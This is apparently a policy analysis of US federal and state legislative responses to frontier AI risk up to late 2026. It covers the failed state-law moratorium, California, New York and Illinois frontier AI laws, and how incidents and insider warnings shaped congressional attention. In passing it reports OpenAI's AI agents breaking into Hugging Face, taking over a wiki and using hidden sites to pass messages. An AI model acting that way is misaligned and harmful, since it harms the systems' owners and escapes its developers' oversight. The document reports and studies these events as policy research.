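In 2025 Cruz tried to use President Trump's tax and spending bill to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Under a later version, a state that kept enforcing its AI laws could lose its share of a $42 billion federal broadband programme. Supporters said that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in competing with China. Altman told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with them all.

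The moratorium's opponents had little in common. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists among them 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* adds legislators from all 50 states. Governors wanted to defend states' rights, musicians wanted to stop companies from copying their voices, and consumer groups wanted to keep laws against robocalls and deepfakes. AI safety advocates called the moratorium a gift to the industry.

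Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She warned that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

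The outcome depended heavily on Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, the home of country music. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws that protect children and performers. She then backed out, saying the moratorium could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Tech Policy Press, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed removing it entirely, and the Senate voted early on 1 July.

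The margin makes senators look more united than they were. Hours earlier the moratorium had seemed likely to survive, and Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. Once it was clear he would lose, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

A combination of framings defeated the moratorium. Senators could vote against it for different reasons, and it was so broad that it threatened almost everyone who had worked on a state AI law. Its supporters lost even though their main argument, rivalry with China, is usually well received in Congress. People worried about loss of control were part of the coalition against it, but senators emphasized children, artists and states' rights much more when explaining their votes.

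The vote let states keep making their own rules but created no new protection. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of the states' rules in court.

### Four state bills on frontier AI

California offers the best chance to separate the effect of a risk's framing from the effect of the policy requested. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, which dealt with catastrophes caused by frontier models, such as attacks with biological weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom decided on the two bills exactly a year apart. New York and Illinois later passed similar laws.

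| Bill | Main duties on developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Be able to shut a model down, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million in damage, hire outside auditors | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Law, in force since January 2026 |
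| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Law, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | Law, takes effect in January 2027 |

The details of the three laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The framing changed somewhat between the two California bills, but what they required of companies changed much more. Wiener presented SB 1047 mainly as a safety bill and gave SB 53 the title Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, though SB 53 still covers catastrophic risk, including a model that escapes its developer's control. SB 1047 would have let the state sue a company for failing to take enough care, while SB 53 mostly requires a company to say what precautions it takes and report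 when something goes wrong.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not dismiss the danger, and he appointed a group of experts whose 2025 report recommended more transparency. Wiener drew on that report for SB 53.

The companies' positions also changed. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The US Senate had also rejected the moratorium before Newsom signed SB 53. Asking for less probably helped SB 53, but the bill also had expert support, weaker opposition and a clearer sign that states could act.

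New York made similar changes within a single bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to drop this ban and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The bill's description of the danger stayed much the same.

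Illinois's law includes independent audits, which failed in California as part of SB 1047 in 2024, less than two years earlier. This is evidence against the idea that only modest requests succeed. The two states had different governors, and by July 2026 legislators had seen two other states adopt frontier AI laws without driving the companies away.

### Why framing alone does not explain the results

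This table sets out how far each framing had got.

| Framing | Hearings or briefings | Bills in Congress | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and loss of control | Senate hearings in May and July 2023 | Energy Department testing, a ban on superintelligence | A Pentagon planning committee, and part of the definition of catastrophe in state law |
| Rivalry with China | Classified briefings, House hearing in June 2025 | Priority for American chip buyers, which passed only the Senate | Export controls from the Commerce Department |
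| Children and fake sexual images | Testimony from victims and parents | Kids Online Safety Act, GUARD Act | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Biological and cyber misuse | House hearing in December 2025 | A study of AI and biological weapons | Planning and reporting duties in state laws |
| Jobs | Senate roadmap forum on the workforce | Data-centre moratorium, layoff reports | No federal law |

People who use different framings also tend to ask for different things, so the last column alone doesn't show that an adviser should talk about children. Campaigners against fake sexual images asked for removal within 48 hours, while witnesses who feared extinction asked for licences and a new agency. If the campaigners had asked for a licence for every image generator, they might have failed too.

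Organised opposition to a bill usually grows with how much companies would lose from it. A platform that already removes illegal images loses little when Congress sets a deadline for removing them, but a frontier developer could lose a great deal if the government delayed its next model. The same companies may therefore support one AI bill and hire lobbyists against another, whatever problem each bill describes.

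Victims affect both hearings and votes. Garcia could describe what happened to her son, and a senator who voted for the moratorium would have had to justify that vote to her. Witnesses who testify about loss of control have only test results and arguments, so members can more easily postpone acting on their concerns.

Timing also matters, so a framing that failed in 2023 might do better now with the same wording. Altman's first hearing took place when most senators were only starting to learn about AI, and the Illinois audits became law after three more years of rapid progress.

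The California and New York bills address roughly the same danger but propose different requirements, which makes them more informative than the table. They suggest that an adviser who replaces "extinction" with "child safety" but still wants a licensing system would face nearly the same opposition.

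## Do incidents and insider warnings move legislatures more than briefings do?

A bill that fails one year can pass unchanged the next because of events in between. In 2026, the US Congress faced three shocks about frontier AI in about five months. In April, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone.

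### Three theories of political attention

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why politicians suddenly take up some subjects and ignore others, drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three mostly independent "streams". The first is problems, which officials notice through statistics, complaints or disasters. The second is policies, the proposals that specialists draft and revise for years, often with no immediate prospect of using them. The third is politics, such as elections and changes in the public mood.

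A "policy window" opens briefly when a problem becomes urgent or an election changes who is in charge. On this theory, an adviser should have a draft bill and a willing sponsor beforehand, because there is little time to attach a proposal to the problem. Until a window opens, years of briefings may look like a failure, because their main effect is to get people used to an idea.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents can open policy windows. He defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, and concentrated on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public also learn of it at almost the same time, so nobody can prepare an account of it in advance. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed an oil pollution law the next year,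 ending more than a decade of deadlock.

Birkland found that events matter most when an organised group is ready to explain what went wrong and propose a remedy. Nuclear accidents had less effect on policy than oil spills, partly because supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both well organised. An adviser on AI can therefore expect companies to offer their own explanation of any incident.

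Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that legislatures can't respond smoothly to new information because they can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they ignore many warnings and then react strongly. In US federal spending, they found more tiny yearly changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones than a bell-shaped distribution would produce. If AI policy follows the same pattern, twice as many briefings won't produce twice as much action, and nobody can predict which warning will set off a jump.

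### April: a model that Anthropic would not release

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, later found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped, putting it about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its improvement in finding flaws was less clear (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026).

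On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives, academics and policy specialists. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), an article on the website of a Democrat who took part, reports that many members worried openly about Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but urged the government to fund AI safety research.

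The members raised a range of issues. One asked about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, and another about fake pornography. A third feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let the armed forces kill someone, and a fourth raised AI's energy use. The chair, Eric Burlison, asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. So Mythos prompted members to discuss AI but did not lead them to any particular remedy.

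Mythos is also hard to classify as an event or a briefing. Nobody had suffered an attack, and most of what Congress knew about the danger came from the company, which privately briefed House committee staff that same month.

### July: the break-in at Hugging Face

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act at the end of June, which would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Irwin noted that, as of late October, no other bill in Congress would have forced the company to reveal the attack.

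This sequence fits Kingdon's account, because the proposal was ready before the problem became widely known. Moran could write the bill without predicting the attack because he could draw on incident-reporting laws that California and New York had already passed.

The break-in fits Birkland's definition better than Mythos does. It was sudden, had an identifiable victim, and suggested that worse could follow. But the public learned about it gradually. The agents had also taken over a German wiki for two months (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). In the second week of September, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten more undisclosed sites to pass messages.

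The public can see an oil spill, but when an AI agent breaks into a computer network, the developer may be the only one who knows what happened, and can often choose when to tell others. A law requiring developers to report such incidents would inform regulators. If officials also published some of the reports, Congress would hear about incidents that now stay private, and advisers would have more focusing events to cite.

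Companies sometimes tell officials before the public. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, having already told the US government.

### September: Coxon's warning

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and gave up his shares when he left. On 8 September he posted on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Current employees publicly agreed, including Samuel Marks, who wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years".

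Solender (2026) reported in the Axios article *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans, including Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, who wanted a special session on AI. By comparison, ControlAI's small Washington team had briefed 18 members in about nine months. The comparison favors Coxon because a member can post a statement in a minute, but the difference in speed is still large.

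Coxon's warning was newsworthy because of who he was and what he had given up, since he did not reveal a new accident or publish a new test. Aides judge technical claims similarly, by asking whether they can trust the person making them. A researcher who gives up shares to speak is harder to dismiss as a salesman than a chief executive who says the same thing.

The timing also helped Coxon's warning. Congress was about to return from its summer recess, and the midterm elections were eight weeks away. Members had less opportunity to respond in August, when the Hugging Face disclosure was new. The louder reaction in September therefore doesn't prove that an insider's warning has more effect than an incident. The warning may have worked partly because the incident had made it easier to believe.

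#### The shocks created demand for briefings

On 14 September Chuck Schumer, then the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure, according to *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP news agency article published by eNCA.

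Senator Bernie Sanders had already arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. They would share an hour. Stan pointed out that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

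Inviting no companies protected senators from industry bias, but the list of speakers leaned towards caution, because Hinton and Tegmark were already well known for urging it. Cotra could tell senators what the agents had done, and a sceptical researcher could have helped them judge what it meant.

The Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September was more public. It was about the break-in, and the witnesses included people who had studied such problems for years, among them Daniel Kokotajlo and Chris Painter. The subcommittee might not have invited them that month if the break-in had not happened. But without witnesses like them, senators would have known only that something alarming had happened, not how many agents took part or what a law could require.

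### Why Congress did not act before the election

The House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson refused to hurry, telling CNN that if Congress "just races in" with an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". He preferred to meet the heads of AI companies and planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres.

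Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But by 16 September, the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel 2026) similarly found that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI but that doing so might take a while.

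Democrats disagreed about the remedy. Sanders wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while others wanted tougher safety reviews or mandatory reporting. Committees on national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection also split responsibility for AI and rarely act together. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had become urgent, but the politics were unfavourable and several policies competed.

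#### President Trump's changing position

Most Republicans were unlikely to pass a law that President Trump opposed, and his position was unclear. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. He also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Two weeks later, he said leading technology companies had signed an accord to police themselves.

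On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

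His administration did more than these remarks suggest. In early August, before Coxon's warning, it had introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December the task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. An adviser who relied on the president's speeches would have missed that some in the administration were willing to act.

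#### Doubts about the people giving the warnings

A senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, speaking anonymously to Axios, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. This is one lawmaker's opinion, but the risk is easy to overlook because politicians rarely announce that they have stopped trusting an adviser.

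The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, saying it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning a lot about AI when such a committee could "do that work for me". Coxon's warning had helped put that proposal on the agenda, so it may have moved this lawmaker towards action without persuading them that he was right.

Others distrusted the companies. Days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, had already called the issue "so straightforward", saying that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". But Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who was about to leave Congress, wrote, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." He argued that technology executives write the laws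 that govern them and pay for politicians' campaigns, as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*.

Massie's suspicion is reasonable, but it applies less well to someone who resigns and gives up shares. It is a better reason to check who wrote a bill than to ignore the danger the bill describes.

### How far the attention had got by December

Attention to a shock often fades within weeks, but in this case it lasted into December, probably because the election renewed it. On 3 November the Democrats won control of both chambers, and with it subpoena power, from January 2027. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) began tracking the AI and technology investigations that members said they would pursue.

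AI also became an issue in the contest to lead the new Senate majority. On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He said the Senate was "acting too slowly" and its next leader should have a plan for AI regulation from the first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026)). He asked for outside evaluation of models and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without people. Van Hollen replied with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluations and legal liability for developers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella (2026)).

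#### A select committee and a caucus

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI soon after Coxon's warning. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico backed the idea in late September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Hickenlooper raised it again in his letter. By 20 November, Senate Democrats were debating how best to set rules quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

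Gallego wanted the committee to cover national security, workers, children, privacy, elections, infrastructure and energy (Office of Senator Gallego). A committee with so many subjects could still neglect loss of control, much as discussion at the April roundtable drifted from one worry to another.

The committee's powers would matter more than its list of subjects. Some House members privately objected that a select committee might take work from existing committees. Congress could satisfy them by letting the select committee hold hearings but not write bills, as with the House select committee on China. Van Hollen and Elissa Slotkin both preferred a joint committee of the two chambers. Slotkin's model is the 1946 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could send bills to both chambers, a power joint committees rarely have. The Center for American Progress also favours a joint committee,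 mainly because of the danger from AI that automates AI research.

If Jones and Baumgartner are right, a new committee could be the most lasting result of the autumn. Its staff would keep working on AI after the public lost interest, and advisers would have experts to call. But the rest of Congress would rely even more on that small group's judgement.

In the House, Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer were launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in early December. A caucus is an informal group that can't send a bill to the floor or compel testimony, but it can hold regular discussions. Zelizer's caucus experiment in a state legislature suggests that such discussions can reduce members' reluctance to support the other party's bills.

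#### Hearings on other subjects

In the first week of December, the House and Senate questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had been diverted to China. That same week, a House science subcommittee held a hearing on how AI was "improving American lives", in the words of its title (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). Even a busy week for AI in Congress could leave little time for frontier AI risk. The Nvidia hearings were easier to organise because they had a scandal, a named executive and an existing fight over export controls.

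The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (4 December 2026) described Democrats as seeing the pace of AI development as a reason to act. But Congress still had not passed a law requiring frontier developers to test their models or report incidents.

### Which bills existed before the shocks?

Dozens of AI bills were already before Congress when members returned in September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table lists the bills most relevant to frontier AI, along with three later proposals.

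| Bill | First known step | Main provision | Latest shock before that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission Act | Announced June 2023 | A 20-member commission to study AI | None of the three |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Introduced September 2025 | Energy Department tests of advanced models | None of the three |
| Jay Obernolte's standards bill | Approved by a House committee in June 2026 | A legal basis for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Mythos |
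| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced June 2026 | Reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches | Mythos |
| Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | Developers must be able to shut down or slow their models | Mythos, or possibly Hugging Face |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Audits and transparency reports | Mythos, or possibly Hugging Face |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | By early December 2026 | A regulator that can block dangerous models | Coxon |
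| SAFE AI Act | Draft, early December 2026 | Government testers inside AI companies, limits on the pace of development | Coxon |
| MONITOR Act | Early December 2026 | A licence before a company can release an advanced model | Coxon |

The first entry is from *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023). The information on the committee vote on Obernolte's bill is from *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026).

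The FRONTIER Act offers the best comparison because it existed before and after Coxon's warning. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the July version, which proposed audits and transparency reports. By December its sponsor, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, had revised it to create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Bills now included measures that witnesses had requested without success in 2023, such as licensing and a new regulator.

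Members had also changed their minds about state laws. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

However, Obernolte, the Republican who had co-led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, had not formally joined the new version by early December, though the two were still talking. The Democrats had also just won both chambers, so they could ask for more in 2027 than they could in July. The election may have contributed as much to the stronger text as Coxon or the break-in did.

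### Two readings of 2026

On one reading, an incident and an insider's warning moved Congress to act when briefings could not. Advisers had warned Congress about loss of control since at least 2023, and senators' main response was to ask for further study. Then AI agents broke into a company, an insider resigned, and within three months members had drafted bills that would let the government stop a model.

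The other reading is that earlier work determined which legislators were ready to act. Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree, proposed an AI commission in 2023 and was promoting the Kill Switch Act within days of Coxon's post. Moran already had his reporting bill. In October, Beyer and Sara Jacobs floated a bill that combined parts of Moran's two bills, according to Irwin. They and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published the SAFE AI Act draft in December. If that draft grew out of the October proposal, as seems likely, part of the strongest bill predates Coxon's warning.

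An invented example shows how both readings could be partly right. Suppose Congress acts only when pressure reaches 100, two years of briefings add 60, and an incident then adds 50. The total is 110, so Congress acts, and observers credit the incident because it came last. But Congress wouldn't have acted on the briefings or the incident alone. The first reading is fully correct only if the incident could have raised the pressure to 100 without the briefings.

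The evidence favours the first reading for public attention, since briefings had never brought dozens of members forward in three days. It favours the second for the content of the bills, because several sponsors and provisions were in place by July. But that timing doesn't prove that briefings produced the bills. Lieu's own training may explain his interest, and Irwin doesn't say who, if anyone, persuaded Moran to write his bill. Briefers may also have chosen to visit members who already cared about AI.

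The state laws complicate the first interpretation. California, New York and Illinois all passed their frontier AI laws before Coxon spoke, so a legislature can evidently regulate frontier AI without a shock as large as September's.

#### What would tell them apart

Public records could answer part of this question. Congress publishes the date each member cosponsors a bill. If most new cosponsors of the AI Incident Reporting Act after September had never supported an AI safety bill, the shocks probably reached new people. If most had, the shocks mainly prompted already interested members to act. Researchers could also compare the text of the December bills with earlier drafts and with papers advisers had sent the sponsors.

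Interviews with aides would help if researchers held them soon, before memories fade and staff leave. An aide could say what they opened first when Coxon's post appeared, whom they phoned, and when they had first met that person.

The best test would begin before the next incident. An advisory group could randomly choose 100 congressional offices to brief and 100 to leave unbriefed for now. If support for a reporting bill rose after the incident from 4% to 30% among the briefed offices and from 2% to 12% among the others, the increases would be 26 and 10 points, so the briefings would have made the incident's effect 16 points larger. If support rose to about 30% in both groups, the briefings would have added almost nothing.
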